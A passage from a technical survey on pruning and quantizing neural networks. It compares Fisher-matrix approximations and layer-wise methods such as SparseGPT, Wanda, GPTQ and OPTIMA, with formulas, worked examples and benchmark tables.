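Fisher information applies to models that assign probabilities to answers. Write $p(y \mid x, w)$ for the probability that the network gives to answer $y$ on input $x$, and let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. For each training input $x_n$, draw a label $\hat y_n$ from the network's own probabilities, and let $\hat g_n$ be the gradient of the loss with $\hat y_n$ treated as the right answer. The Fisher matrix is

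$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\hat y_n \sim p(y \mid x_n, w)}\big[\hat g_n \hat g_n^\top\big]$$

Squared error fits this scheme if we treat the output $o_k$ as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. A label drawn from that distribution equals $o_k$ plus random noise $\varepsilon$, so the gradient is $-\varepsilon X_k$. Since $\varepsilon^2$ averages 1, the Fisher matrix is the average of $X_k X_k^\top$, which is the matrix Optimal Brain Surgeon uses.

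We can estimate curvature from first derivatives here because, by a standard identity, the product $\hat g \hat g^\top$ averaged over labels drawn from the model equals the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. $F$ is therefore the Hessian the loss would have if the network's probabilities were correct. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap between $F$ and the actual Hessian, and the bound shrinks to zero as the network's errors approach zero.

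### True labels and sampled labels

Many implementations skip the sampling and use the labels in the training set. With $g_n$ as the ordinary gradient on example $n$, this gives the empirical Fisher, whose diagonal is the average squared gradient of each weight:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^\top, \qquad \hat F_{ii} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{n,i}^2$$

Suppose that a network has two weights and that three examples give the gradients $(3, 1)$, $(-2, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Then

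$$\hat F = \frac{1}{3}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\right] \approx \begin{pmatrix} 4.67 & 0.67 \\ 0.67 & 0.67 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the Fisher diagonal is $(4.67,\ 0.67)$. If the weights are 0.5 and 1, Damage's formula gives them saliencies of 0.58 and 0.33, so the larger weight is the better one to delete.

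The choice of labels can greatly change the estimate. For example, a two-label classifier with a single weight and an input of 1 might give the right label a probability of 0.9. The gradient is −0.1 for the right label and 0.9 for the wrong one, so the Fisher information is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$, which is the exact curvature of this loss. The empirical Fisher is 0.01, a ninth of that. If the training label had been the unlikely one, the empirical Fisher would have been 0.81, nine times too large.

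Kunstner and colleagues' main objection is that, with squared error, the empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by the squared error on that example. A large network that fits its training data almost perfectly has gradients close to zero on every example, so its empirical Fisher nearly vanishes while the Hessian generally does not. The empirical and true Fisher agree at a minimum only if the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data for its capacity. When Kunstner and colleagues used the matrices to rescale gradient steps, the empirical Fisher sometimes gave steps almost opposite to those from the true Fisher. Martens had raised a similar objection in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014). Saving computation is not much of a reason to use the empirical Fisher, because drawing a single label per example gives an unbiased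 estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

Singh and Alistarh (2020) defended the use of the empirical Fisher for pruning in *WoodFisher*. In small image classifiers, they found that the empirical Fisher and the Hessian had a similar structure and differed mainly in scale. An optimizer needs the right scale because it sets the step size, but multiplying all saliencies by the same number doesn't change their ranking. They also did not find that gradients on individual examples vanished in their trained networks.

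The reply is sound if the estimate is off by roughly the same factor for every weight. But the empirical Fisher underweights examples that the network already gets right with confidence, so it can underrate a weight that matters mainly for those examples.

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) gives a sense of how much accuracy is lost by approximating the Fisher. It tests elastic weight consolidation, which trains a network on one task after another and protects the earlier tasks by penalizing each weight for moving a distance $d_i$ from its old value. The penalty is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2} F_{ii} d_i^2$, which is Optimal Brain Damage's parabola with an adjustable strength $\lambda$. It depends on the sizes of the Fisher values as well as their order, so this is a harder test of the approximations than ranking weights. On a sequence of five image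 tasks, final accuracy was 69.53% without the penalty, 83.28% with the empirical Fisher, 83.77% with one sampled label per example, and 84.91% with an exact average over all labels.

The empirical Fisher therefore gave about nine tenths of the benefit. The remaining gap of 1.6 points is about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs are treated as independent, so it is weak evidence of a real difference. The exact calculation on 500 examples reached 84.57% and took less time than the empirical Fisher on the full data, so it is the better choice here.

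### What each approximation discards

Using the Fisher matrix avoids computing second derivatives, but the matrix is as large as the Hessian and takes as much memory to store. Reducing the memory requires ignoring some of the interactions between weights.

| Approximation | Numbers stored for a billion weights | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | $10^{18}$ | No interactions |
| Blocks of 1,000 weights | $10^{12}$ | Interactions between blocks |
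| Kronecker factors, square layers | $2 \times 10^9$ | Interactions between layers, and any link between a layer's inputs and its gradients |
| Fisher diagonal | $10^9$ | All interactions |
| Hessian-vector product | $10^9$ | Individual interactions, keeping one weighted sum per weight |
| Adam's running average | $10^9$, already stored | All interactions, and the separate gradients of the examples |

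Pruning with the Fisher diagonal can do worse than pruning by magnitude. Singh and Alistarh found this once they removed more than 30% of the weights from ResNet-20, a small image classifier, in one step without retraining. They had estimated the diagonal from 16,000 examples, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the result.

WoodFisher keeps only square blocks along the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Within each block, it computes the inverse with the same recursion as Optimal Brain Surgeon, but uses gradients of the loss instead of the output. A few hundred gradients are usually enough. On ResNet-20, accuracy after pruning rose steadily as the blocks grew from 20 weights to whole layers, which is good evidence that the interactions discarded by smaller blocks mattered. WoodFisher beat magnitude pruning by about 5 points at 70% sparsity and 10 points at 80%, but retraining between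 pruning steps shrank the advantage. On the larger ResNet-50, WoodFisher reached 75.21% accuracy at 90% sparsity, compared with 75.15% for magnitude pruning. At 98% sparsity, it reached 65.55%, compared with 64.28%.

Kronecker factors exploit the way gradients arise inside a layer. On one example, the gradient for the weight from input $c$ to output $r$ is $a_c g_r$, where $a_c$ is the input and $g_r$ is the slope of the loss with respect to that output. The Fisher entry for two weights in the layer is the average of a product of four such numbers, and the approximation splits it into two averages:

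$$\mathbb{E}[a_c a_{c'}\, g_r g_{r'}] \approx \mathbb{E}[a_c a_{c'}]\; \mathbb{E}[g_r g_{r'}]$$

The approximation now needs only one table for pairs of inputs and another for pairs of outputs. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two tables hold 34 million numbers instead of $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the whole approximation. The split is exact if the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients. But if $a = 2$ and $g = 0$ on half the examples, and $a = 0$ and $g = 2$ on the other half, the weight's gradient is always zero, yet the approximation gives it a curvature of $2 \times 2 = 4$.

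van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The LLM Surgeon*, applied Kronecker factors to language models with up to 7 billion weights. They deleted whole rows and columns of the weight tables, 20% of the weights in all, and measured perplexity, where lower is better.

| Curvature used | Updates surviving weights | OPT-6.7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (magnitude pruning) | No | 16,747 | 347,960 |
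| Diagonal, inputs only | No | 7,570 | 15,630 |
| Diagonal, inputs and gradients | No | 11.28 | 9.14 |
| Full Kronecker factors | Yes | 11.02 | 6.18 |
| Unpruned model | | 10.86 | 5.12 |

The pruned model still worked when the curvature estimate included gradients, but was ruined when it used inputs alone. Inputs, which layer-wise Hessians also use, measure how much a layer's output will change but not how much the loss depends on that output. Accounting for interactions between weights and updating the surviving weights helped Llama-2-7B much more than OPT-6.7B.

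The LLM Surgeon's main drawback was its running time. Makni, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2026), in *Two for the Price of One*, minimize the same Kronecker-factored loss with a faster solver. They decompose the two tables once, so the main step of each iteration needs only matrix multiplications and one division per weight. On the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B, their solver ran more than 28 times faster than the LLM Surgeon, even on weaker hardware, and gave lower perplexity. They have also used it on a model with 27 billion weights, so curvature that includes gradients is no longer limited to small models.

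A Hessian-vector product takes a different route. Multiplying the Hessian by one fixed vector requires only a few passes through the network, and nobody has to write the matrix out. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, use this to compute the score

$$\sum_j h_{ij}\, d_i d_j$$

for each weight $i$, with $d$ set equal to the weights themselves. The score uses the actual Hessian, including interactions between layers and the term that Surgeon dropped.

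However, this score assumes that every weight in the network shrinks at once. In the earlier example with weights of 1 and −1, deleting either one alone raises the loss by 0.5, but the score for each is only 0.1 because it assumes the other shrinks too.

To check the scores, Sun, Fang and colleagues switched off neurons in ResNet-32 one at a time and recorded the change in loss. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 kinds of images, the average rank correlation between score and change in loss within a layer was 0.44 for Apoptosis, 0.30 for Surgeon and 0.27 for magnitude. On the ten-class CIFAR-10, Apoptosis reached 0.42, just above the 0.41 for a score that uses only gradients. With 80% of ResNet-50's individual weights removed, accuracy was 47.1% for Apoptosis, 26.2% for CHITA, a method based on the Fisher matrix, and 16.1% for magnitude pruning. With 50% removed, CHITA was ahead of Apoptosis,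 76.0% to 73.4%. These results do not come from the Hessian alone, because the team added each weight's magnitude to its score after finding that some gradients had vanished.

### Recycling Adam's running average

Adam, the optimizer behind much of modern training, already stores a number for each weight that resembles the Fisher diagonal. After each batch of $B$ examples, it updates a running average of squared gradients:

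$$v \leftarrow \alpha v + (1-\alpha)\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B} g_n\Big)^2$$

In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this average, which they call the "Squisher", can replace the Fisher diagonal. By "Fisher" they mean the empirical Fisher, so their experiments don't show how it or the Squisher compares with the true Fisher.

The Fisher diagonal squares each example's gradient and then sums, while Adam sums the gradients in a batch and then squares. For the three gradients in the earlier example, squaring first gives $(14, 2)$ and summing first gives $(0, 4)$. Summing first makes the first weight look irrelevant because its gradients cancel, even though it has the larger Fisher value.

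When labels are sampled from the model, summing the gradients before squaring them gives the same result on average as squaring them first. Each gradient averages to zero over the sampled labels, so the cross terms $\hat g_n \hat g_m$ in the squared sum do too. This isn't guaranteed with true labels. But near a minimum, the average gradient over the whole training set is close to zero, so the squared gradients of random batches average roughly the Fisher diagonal divided by $B$.

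Adam's average also includes gradients from earlier weights. At the usual setting of $\alpha = 0.999$, a squared gradient keeps about 37% of its original influence after 1,000 steps. (Li and colleagues give 10,000 steps, which would require $\alpha = 0.9999$.)

They compared the two measures and a baseline that uses neither in six settings. The figures are average accuracies or benchmark scores in percent, except for dataset ranking, where 1 would mean the best dataset always came first.

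| Setting | Fisher diagonal | Adam's average | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-weighted averaging of eight T5-Large models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Merging RoBERTa text classifiers by gradient matching | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 |
| Pruning 75% of VGG-13, an image classifier | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| FISH Mask, a choice of which fine-tuned weights to keep, on BERT-Large | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| Ranking classification and regression datasets for preliminary fine-tuning | 0.421 | 0.468 | 0.136 |
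| Elastic weight consolidation on CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 |

The baselines were plain averaging for the two merging settings, random masks for both pruning and FISH Mask, dataset size for the ranking, and, for elastic weight consolidation, training without a penalty.

Adam's average was close to the Fisher diagonal in most rows, and its lead in the first row depended on which checkpoints were merged. Li and colleagues got that result by merging the models from the end of training. When they merged each model's best checkpoint instead, the Fisher diagonal did better, with 59.0% against 55.1%. They suspect that Adam's average needs enough training steps to settle. Pruning after 10 passes through the data instead of 15 also reversed the order, to 64.0% for the Fisher diagonal and 64.3% for Adam's average, but that difference is within the noise.

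A common scale factor has no effect on five of the six settings, but it changes the strength of the penalty in elastic weight consolidation. On CIFAR-100, Adam's average without rescaling gave 61.53% accuracy, no better than using no penalty. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.95, which gives recent gradients more weight, reduced accuracy from 75.30% to 72.80%. Squaring the summed gradients at the end of training, with no running average, gave 75.38%, so squaring after summing, rather than before, did little harm there.

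Li and colleagues conclude that Adam's average consistently beats the baselines, but their full results include an exception. They tested elastic weight consolidation on scrambled digit images, and in the version where the network must tell apart classes from all the tasks at once, accuracy was 48.25% with the Fisher diagonal, 46.73% with no penalty and 29.64% with Adam's average.

The time saved varies widely. Computing the Fisher diagonal took about eight hours for the T5 models and two and a half seconds for pruning, while loading Adam's average took less than a second in every case. However, developers seldom release the optimizer's stored values with a model, so mostly only those who trained the model can use this shortcut.

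The pruning comparison is also weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any sensible ranking of weights beats a random mask. Li and colleagues did not compare either measure with magnitude pruning, which had outperformed the Fisher diagonal at all but the lowest sparsities in Singh and Alistarh's experiments.

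## Pruning and quantizing large models layer by layer

Researchers adapted Optimal Brain Surgeon to models with billions of weights by changing the loss it uses. They measure how much deleting a weight changes the output of its layer, rather than the error of the whole network. This approach, called layer-wise reconstruction, makes the Hessian small enough to invert, and most methods that prune large language models without retraining rely on it. It also works for quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

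### One small Hessian per layer

A layer's weights form a matrix $W$ with one row per output and one column per input. To prune the layer, one runs some sample text, the calibration data, through the model and collects the inputs that reach the layer in a matrix $X$, with one column per token (a word or part of a word). The layer's original outputs are $WX$, and the task is to find a sparse matrix $\hat W$ that nearly reproduces them:

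$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|WX - \hat W X\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to a limit on the nonzero weights in } \hat W$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the squares of all the entries. Each output depends on only one row of $W$, so the error is a sum with one term per row. If a row changes by $d$, its term is

$$\|d^\top X\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top (2XX^\top)\, d$$

This is the expression that Optimal Brain Surgeon minimizes, with $H = 2XX^\top$. The extremal and quadratic approximations are exact here, because the original weights make the error zero and the error is quadratic in the weights. The layer-wise loss is itself an approximation, since a small change in one layer's output can still cause large errors later in the network.

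For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full Hessian would still be far too large to invert. But weights in different rows do not interact, and every row receives the same inputs, so the Hessian consists of 4,096 identical blocks. Afriat, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOONSHOT* that a single inversion covers them all. One can also add up $XX^\top$ batch by batch instead of storing $X$. In Roux and colleagues' example of a LLaMA-2-7B layer, 128 text samples produce an $X$ with 524,288 columns, while $XX^\top$ is only 4,096 by 4,096.

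### From Optimal Brain Compression to SparseGPT

Dong, Chen and Pan brought Optimal Brain Surgeon down to the scale of a layer in 2017, with a method they called layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon. Frantar and Alistarh's Optimal Brain Compression (2022) then split each layer into rows and made the repeated inversions cheaper, as Su and Wang (2026) explain in *ROSE*. After deleting weight $q$ from a row, one step of Gaussian elimination removes it from the inverse Hessian:

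$$H^{-1} \leftarrow H^{-1} - \frac{1}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\, H^{-1}_{:,q}\, H^{-1}_{q,:}$$

The step fills row and column $q$ with zeros, and the remaining entries form the exact inverse for the unpruned weights. For a row of 4,096 weights, this takes about 17 million operations, compared with about 70 billion for a new inversion.

However, different rows lose different weights, so after the first deletion each row needs its own inverse Hessian. Deleting half the weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 layer takes about 2,048 eliminations in each of 4,096 rows, for a total of $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations. A 7-billion-weight model has more than 200 weight matrices at least this large.

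*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) avoids computing a separate inverse for each row by processing the columns from left to right, in all rows at once. At column $i$, it deletes the weights that the mask marks for removal and compensates by adjusting only the weights to the right. Weights to the left no longer change, whether or not they were pruned. All rows therefore have the same set of adjustable weights at each step, even though their masks differ, so they can share the inverse of $H_{i:,i:}$, the part of the Hessian that covers column $i$ and those after it.

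A single calculation produces all these inverses in advance. The Cholesky decomposition writes $H^{-1}$ as $LL^\top$, where $L$ has zeros above its diagonal, and Su and Wang prove that

$$[H_{i:,i:}]^{-1} = L_{i:,i:}\, L_{i:,i:}^\top$$

The saliency of a weight $w_i$ is then $w_i^2 / (2L_{ii}^2)$, and the update for the columns that remain is $-(w_i / L_{ii})\, L_{i:,i}$. SparseGPT chooses the mask for one block of columns at a time (128 columns in Su and Wang's experiments), using weights that already include the compensation for earlier deletions.

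Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, the largest openly available language models at the time, in under 4.5 hours each. They deleted 60% of the weights, more than 100 billion, with a negligible increase in perplexity and no retraining.

Some deletions raise the loss more because the order is fixed. In the earlier three-weight example, deleting weight 2 raises the loss by 0.243 if weight 1 can adjust. In left-to-right order, weight 1 is already final when weight 2 is deleted, and weight 3 does not interact with weight 2. Neither can compensate, so the loss rises by 1.28. Swapping the first two columns brings the rise back to 0.243.

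Su and Wang found this problem in real models. In one attention layer of LLaMA2-7B, the large weights are concentrated in a few blocks of columns, and the reconstruction error jumped when SparseGPT reached one of these blocks near the end, with few columns left to compensate. The earlier they moved the block, the smaller the final error. Their method, ROSE, estimates in advance which weights SparseGPT will delete and how much error each block will cause, then processes the worst blocks first and, within each block, the worst columns first. Optimal Brain Surgeon does the opposite, starting with the weight whose deletion does the least harm. That order makes sense when the number of weights to delete isn't fixed in advance, but if half of them have to go anyway, the most harmful deletions should come while there are still plenty of weights left to adjust.

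In another attention layer of the same model, reordering cut the relative reconstruction error from 0.061 to 0.051 at 60% sparsity and from 0.237 to 0.181 at 90%. The effect on the whole model was smaller. At 70% sparsity, perplexity fell from 27.68 to 26.38 on LLaMA2-7B and from 9.34 to 9.29 on LLaMA2-70B. On LLaMA3-8B at 60% sparsity, perplexity rose slightly, from 15.23 to 15.50. ROSE is a quick improvement, adding less than half a minute to the five minutes SparseGPT took on the 7B model, but the fixed order evidently isn't SparseGPT's main weakness.

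### Wanda as Optimal Brain Damage for a layer

Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its input, follows from the same objective if one leaves out the compensation. Suppose that one deletes weight $q$ from a row and leaves the others as they are. Then $d$ has a single nonzero entry, $-w_q$, and the error is

$$w_q^2\,(XX^\top)_{qq} = w_q^2\, \|X_{q,:}\|^2$$

where $X_{q,:}$ contains all the values of input $q$. Taking the square root does not change the ranking and gives Wanda's score, $|w_q|\,\|X_{q,:}\|$. Roux and colleagues derive Wanda in this way. It is also Optimal Brain Damage's formula, $\tfrac{1}{2}h_{qq}w_q^2$, with the layer-wise Hessian in place of the original one.

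Wanda doesn't change the surviving weights, so their scores stay the same and one pass through the calibration data is enough. It compares weights only within a row and deletes the same number from each row, which works better for language models than ranking weights across the whole layer.

Leaving out the compensation matters little at moderate sparsity. In *OPTIMA*, Mozaffari, Kushnir and colleagues (2025) deleted half the weights of LLaMA 3.1 8B and measured a perplexity of 9.64 with Wanda and 9.30 with SparseGPT, compared with 5.84 for the original model. The gap is much wider at 70% sparsity, where Su and Wang measured perplexities of 72.58 with Wanda and 27.68 with SparseGPT for LLaMA2-7B. The 70-billion-weight model was redundant enough that the two methods stayed close, at 10.59 and 9.34.

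### Rounding weights instead of deleting them

Quantization restricts each weight to a few allowed values. A 4-bit weight can take 16 values and needs a quarter of the space of the usual 16-bit weight. Rounding every weight to the nearest allowed value ignores interactions between weights, as magnitude pruning does.

Optimal Brain Surgeon's derivation requires only a small change. Instead of forcing weight $q$ to zero, one forces it to its rounded value $\hat w_q$, so the constraint becomes $d_q = \hat w_q - w_q$. The same Lagrange multiplier argument then gives

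$$d = -\frac{w_q - \hat w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\, H^{-1} e_q, \qquad \Delta L = \frac{(w_q - \hat w_q)^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

Setting $\hat w_q = 0$ turns these back into the pruning formulas.

GPTQ, a quantization method by Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, applies this update to large language models. Like SparseGPT, it builds the Hessian from the layer's inputs (Safari and Hutter, 2026, *SVD-Surgeon*). It rounds one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to the right to compensate for the rounding error, so all rows can again share one Cholesky decomposition.

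Suppose two weights, 1.2 and 0.7, must be rounded to multiples of 0.5, and their Hessian is the same as for the first two weights in the earlier example, with curvatures 1 and 4 and an off-diagonal entry of 1.8. Rounding each weight separately gives 1 and 0.5, with an error of 0.172. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 1, raises the second from 0.7 to 0.79 to compensate, and then rounds it to 1. The error falls to 0.092, even though 0.7 is closer to 0.5 than to 1.

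GPTQ directly applies the 1992 Optimal Brain Surgeon update, but it does not use that paper's saliency to select weights, because it rounds every weight.

### Better masks and exact updates

SparseGPT approximates both parts of the pruning problem, choosing the mask and adjusting the remaining weights. Later work solves each part more thoroughly, which gives some idea of how much accuracy the approximations lose.

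Roux and colleagues worked on the mask and left the surviving weights unchanged. They allow mask entries anywhere between zero and one and require only that the entries add up to no more than $k$, the number of weights to keep. The layer-wise error then has a single valley, and the Frank-Wolfe algorithm can search it:

1. Compute the gradient of the error with respect to each mask entry.
2. Build the zero-one mask that keeps the $k$ weights whose entries would reduce the error fastest.
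3. Move the current mask part of the way towards it, by a fraction $2/(t+2)$ at step $t$.
4. After about 2,000 steps, keep the weights with the $k$ largest entries and delete the rest.

Starting from Wanda's mask, the algorithm lowered the layer-wise error by 20% to 40% on average, and by up to 80% in some layers. But the unrestricted version consistently produced worse models than Wanda did. It deleted important weights, even though the layer outputs were closer to the originals. Roux and colleagues got good results only after protecting the weights with the highest Wanda scores. The best setting reserved 90% of the places in the mask for these weights and let the algorithm fill the rest. This reduced perplexity on LLaMA-3.1-8B at 60% sparsity from 21.53 to 17.97 and raised average accuracy from 48.08% to 51.92%. On DeepSeek-7B, however, perplexity rose from 11.44 to 11.99.

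OPTIMA, by Mozaffari and colleagues, takes the mask as given and adjusts the remaining weights. With the layer-wise Hessian $H$ in place of the original one, the joint problem that Yu and colleagues wrote out splits into one quadratic program per row (minimizing a quadratic function under linear constraints). Solving these programs directly would require a separate inverse for each row, which SparseGPT avoids by using a fixed order. OPTIMA instead uses an iterative solver whose main operation is multiplication by $H$. The rows share $H$, so a GPU can work on thousands of them at once. OPTIMA keeps the existing weights if too few rows in a matrix converge or if the result is no better.

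On five models from the LLaMA and Gemma families with half their weights deleted, OPTIMA raised average accuracy by about 1.1 points with Wanda's masks and 0.5 points with SparseGPT's. On LLaMA 3.1 8B with SparseGPT's mask, OPTIMA's and SparseGPT's updates both gave 57.02% accuracy. SparseGPT's approximate adjustment therefore loses little at this sparsity. The true loss may be slightly larger, because OPTIMA kept the existing weights in more than a quarter of the matrices on the smallest LLaMA model. At 60% sparsity, where pruning had lost more accuracy, OPTIMA raised the accuracy of LLaMA 3.2 3B with Wanda's mask from 38.77% to 42.74%.

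OPTIMA's running time is hard to justify. It took 40 hours to prune an 8-billion-weight model on one GPU, while SparseGPT needs minutes. For LLaMA 3.1 70B with half its weights deleted, 350 hours of computation raised accuracy from 67.04% to 67.30%. An earlier method by Boža solves the same problem in about 14 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model, and OPTIMA beat it by at most 0.15 points.

### Singular values and image models

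Optimal Brain Surgeon's formula applies to any adjustable numbers, and Safari and Hutter use it on a matrix's singular values. A singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple tables,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

where the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the strength of each one. Dropping a term means setting its $\sigma_i$ to zero. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the Hessian of the singular values has only 4,096 rows and columns, so there is no need for layer-wise reconstruction. SVD-Surgeon estimates the curvature of the model's actual loss from its gradients, with the empirical Fisher, and then adjusts the remaining singular values to compensate for those it removes.

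Safari and Hutter added this step to SVD-LLM, an existing compression method. With 70% of OPT-6.7B's parameters removed, perplexity dropped from 944.57 to 47.27. Using the saliency to reselect which singular values to remove lowered it only slightly more, to 46.36, so nearly all the benefit came from the compensation. With half of LLaMA-2-7B's parameters removed, perplexity fell only from 33.28 to 31.14. For this model, Safari and Hutter applied a tenth of the compensation that the formula prescribes, a setting they chose after light manual tuning. Estimating the Hessian is slow, taking about 69 GPU-hours for LLaMA-2-7B at 7.6 seconds for each of 32,768 samples.

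The layer-wise version carries over to image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over several steps, using the same weights each time. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OBS-Diff*, therefore add up the Hessian over all the steps:

$$H = 2\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\, \mathbb{E}[X_t X_t^\top]$$

Here $X_t$ holds the layer's inputs at step $t$. The factor $\alpha_t$ is largest for the first steps, because errors in them affect every later step.

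Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has 2 billion weights, scored 0.90 on ImageReward, a measure of how much people would like an image. It scored 0.65 after OBS-Diff deleted half its weights, and −0.11 after Wanda deleted half. At 60% sparsity, it scored 0.12 with OBS-Diff and −2.06 with Wanda. In a smaller test at 50% sparsity, weighting the steps equally gave 0.636 and OBS-Diff's weighting gave 0.644, so OBS-Diff's advantage over Wanda comes almost entirely from the Surgeon-style saliency and compensation.

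### Where one-shot pruning breaks down

One-shot pruning deletes weights from a trained model without retraining it. For most language models it works up to a sparsity of 50% or 60%. Beyond that it fails quickly, as Su and Wang's perplexity measurements for LLaMA3-8B show. The model's perplexity is 6.14 before pruning.

| Method | 60% sparsity | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 338,000 | 1,620,000 | 8,540,000 | 2,350,000 |
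| Wanda | 23.34 | 123.78 | 986.97 | 10,200 |
| SparseGPT | 15.23 | 40.48 | 203.45 | 1,100 |
| ROSE | 15.50 | 40.29 | 172.14 | 840.10 |

Even the best result at 60% sparsity has about two and a half times the original perplexity, so pruning this model that far damages it considerably. Larger models tolerate more pruning. At 70% sparsity, SparseGPT reduced the average accuracy of LLaMA2-7B from 66.71% to 45.43%, but that of LLaMA2-70B only from 73.62% to 65.37%.

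Part of the damage comes from deleting the same fraction of weights in every layer. Afriat and colleagues cite OWL, a method that removes fewer weights from the more sensitive layers and reduced Wanda's perplexity by 71% at 70% sparsity. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Unseen Frontier* that the layer-wise objective is a deeper cause. Small errors in each layer compound as they pass through the network. Earlier layers also stay fixed while later ones change, and a good sparse model need not reproduce the original's internal signals at all.

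Experiments on masks and updates show that a lower layer-wise error does not guarantee a better model. Roux and colleagues reduced this error but got worse models until they restricted the search. OPTIMA never accepts a higher layer-wise error than the method it starts from, yet it lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B by about three points. In that test, Mozaffari and colleagues deleted two of every four consecutive weights (2:4 sparsity) in the layers outside the attention mechanism.

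Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of a pruned model. On LLaMA 3.2 1B with Wanda's 2:4 mask, OPTIMA raised perplexity from 30.43 to 48.23 but improved accuracy on six tasks by 3.21 points.

An alternative to the layer-wise error is the curvature of the model's training loss, which the Fisher matrix estimates. Afriat and colleagues ran existing pruning methods with each objective, and neither was consistently better. When Llama-3.2-1B was pruned to 60% sparsity with Wanda, its perplexity was 117.71 with the layer-wise error and 88.87 with the Fisher version. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, the layer-wise error did better, with a perplexity of 27.15 against 29.14.

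They then minimized a weighted sum of both. The gradients differ from row to row, so each row of the matrix now has its own Hessian, and inverting thousands of large matrices would be too slow. But gradients from 128 calibration samples add at most 128 independent directions to the shared part, $XX^\top$, so each row's inverse can be computed from the shared inverse with a standard identity that requires inverting only a 128 by 128 matrix. The combined objective lowered Wanda's perplexity at 2:4 sparsity by up to 32.6%. It lowered SparseGPT's by more than 20% in some settings, even though SparseGPT used it only in the attention layers, to save time.

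Lee and colleagues dropped the layer-wise objective altogether. Their method, ELSA, trains the model on its ordinary next-token loss and enforces sparsity with the alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM. It keeps a dense copy of the weights $x$, a sparse copy $z$ and a running record $u$ of the difference between them, and repeats three steps:

1. Train $x$ on the loss plus the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|x - z + u\|^2$, which pulls it towards the sparse copy.
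2. Set $z$ to $x + u$ and delete all but $k$ of its entries.
3. Add $x - z$ to $u$, so that the pull grows wherever the copies still disagree.

Step 2 deletes the entries with the smallest $\hat F_{ii}(x_i + u_i)^2$, where $\hat F_{ii}$ is Adam's running average of squared gradients, reused to approximate the Fisher diagonal. Lee and colleagues compare this to Optimal Brain Surgeon, but because it uses only the diagonal, it is Optimal Brain Damage's score. Training compensates for the deletions in place of Optimal Brain Surgeon's weight update.

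One study compared methods on LLaMA-2-7B with 90% of its weights deleted. ALPS is a layer-wise method that uses ADMM, and LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only small added matrices.

| Method | GPU-hours | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.16 | 20,000 |
| SparseGPT | 0.25 | 1,430 |
| ALPS | 12.57 | 248 |
| Wanda, then LoRA | 4.03 | 92.66 |
| Wanda, then full retraining | 6.56 | 42.40 |
| ELSA | 7.12 | 26.97 |

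Most of the improvement over Wanda comes from training on the real loss, since ordinary retraining already lowers perplexity from 20,000 to 42.40. ELSA's way of choosing the mask during training lowers it further to 26.97, with similar compute. That is still about five times the original model's 5.47, so the claim that ELSA keeps "high model fidelity" at 90% sparsity is too strong. ELSA with 10% of the weights does about as well as SparseGPT with 30%, which had a perplexity of 27.68 in Su and Wang's tests.

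The layer-wise objective therefore causes much of the barrier at 50% to 60% sparsity, but avoiding that objective means training the whole model. ELSA used four 80-gigabyte GPUs for this comparison, while SparseGPT needed one. Lee and colleagues argue that moving data out of GPU memory when it is not in use would narrow the gap.

### Does sparsity make a model faster?

Setting half of a model's weights to zero doesn't necessarily halve its running time. GPUs are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and if the zeros are scattered, the program must also store and look up the position of every remaining weight. Afriat and colleagues write that this unstructured sparsity usually has to be high before it speeds up a GPU.

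The 2:4 pattern trades accuracy for speed on recent NVIDIA chips, which have circuits for it. Su and Wang measured a speedup of 1.23 times on LLaMA2-70B pruned with SparseGPT, well short of the factor of two that halving the arithmetic might suggest. Accuracy falls because the pattern requires deleting two weights in every group of four, even if all four matter. On LLaMA3-8B, SparseGPT reached a perplexity of 16.33 with the 2:4 pattern and 12.20 with the looser 4:8 pattern, which deletes the same number of weights but allows the deletion of any four in each group of eight.

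Newer software has made scattered zeros more useful. Lee and colleagues ran LLaMA-2-7B on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, using MACKO, a storage format and multiplication routine for sparse matrices.

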